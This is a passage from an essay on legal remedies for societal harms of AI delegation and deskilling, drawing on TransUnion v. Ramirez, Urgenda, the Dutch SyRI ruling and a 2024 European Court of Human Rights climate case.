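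American federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete personal harm. The credit agency TransUnion sold a service that compared people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. The service checked only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a group of 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their files. It allowed the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses to claim damages for the inaccurate alerts, but not the other 6,332, because there was no evidence that TransUnion had sent their alerts to any business.

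The ruling prevents people from using the courts to challenge a practice merely because they dislike it. It also means that even if Congress bans a careless automated check, not everyone the check wrongly flags can sue in federal court. Public officials can still act, and the National Board of Trade notes that American states increasingly use consumer law against allegedly addictive design. But it describes this route as fragmented and slow, and action usually starts after the product is in wide use. The EU requires more of developers in advance, although it has postponed some of those requirements.

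### The case against a separate legal category

A law against "societal harm" could let officials interfere with almost anything. China's rules illustrate this worry, since companies there have had to register recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion since 2022. Gilbert + Tobin's *What does safe responsible AI really mean* summarises a Harvard Kennedy School paper that treats China as an exception among AI regimes, most of which start from individual harms and rights. The Chinese state can act quickly without waiting for a victim, but the National Board of Trade also points to the lack of individual freedoms and due process.

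Smuha's proposals carry less of this danger because most of them concern procedure. A duty to publish an assessment doesn't let a minister ban software he finds unhealthy for society, and a court that checks only whether the office followed the rules doesn't have to define society's interests. But opponents could still use lawsuits to delay a useful system for years, as opponents of railways and wind farms have done. Short deadlines for bringing a case would help. A legislature could also name particular duties, such as the 72-hour drill, instead of using the general term.

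Another objection is that adults may delegate what they like, even if that means relying on an app to find their way for the rest of their lives. That seems right, and it also counts against making AI advice deliberately less accurate to keep people learning. But it doesn't follow that the public has to accept the combined result of such choices. If a country needs 60 railway dispatchers who can work without software, the government can pay people to train for the job without restricting anyone else's choices. Regulation is easier to justify for a hospital or a benefits office, whose patients and claimants often did not choose the system.

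The benefits of delegation are also spread across many people, who may not know they have a reason to defend it. Suppose new software would reduce wrong decisions on benefit claims from 3% to 2% in an office that handles 100,000 claims a year. If a legal challenge delays the software by six months, about 500 more people will get a wrong decision, and none of them will know that the delay caused it. An impact assessment should therefore estimate the harm from keeping the old process as well as the risks of the new one. The environmental model doesn't guarantee this, because it developed to protect the environment from projects whose supporters could usually argue for them.

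Finally, individual rights may be enough to address a societal harm. In the *Urgenda* case, a Dutch foundation sued the state over climate change, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life. The state argued that Dutch emissions made little difference to the world's climate, and each accounting firm could make a similar argument about its own juniors. The court answered that every country has to do its part.

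A 2020 case dealt more directly with delegation. Human rights groups and a trade union challenged SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to look for possible benefit and tax fraud. A court in The Hague found that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The ruling protected everyone whose data the government might have used, including people who would never have learned that their data was used.

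These victories depended on rules that let organisations sue on behalf of others, and such rules differ between countries. Smuha expects that most human rights claims will still require proof of individual harm. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints about climate change from four elderly Swiss women because they had not shown that it affected them severely enough. It did hear their association's complaint, and ruled in the association's favour. The court based this exception on the special features of climate change, so an association worried about AI can't count on the same treatment.

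The claimants also needed an existing right that covered the harm. Climate change threatens the right to life, and SyRI's processing of personal data affected the right to privacy. No human right clearly entitles a citizen to live in a country with enough endoscopists who can work without AI. A parliament that wants to keep 300 of them would have to give someone a legal duty to do so before a court could enforce it.
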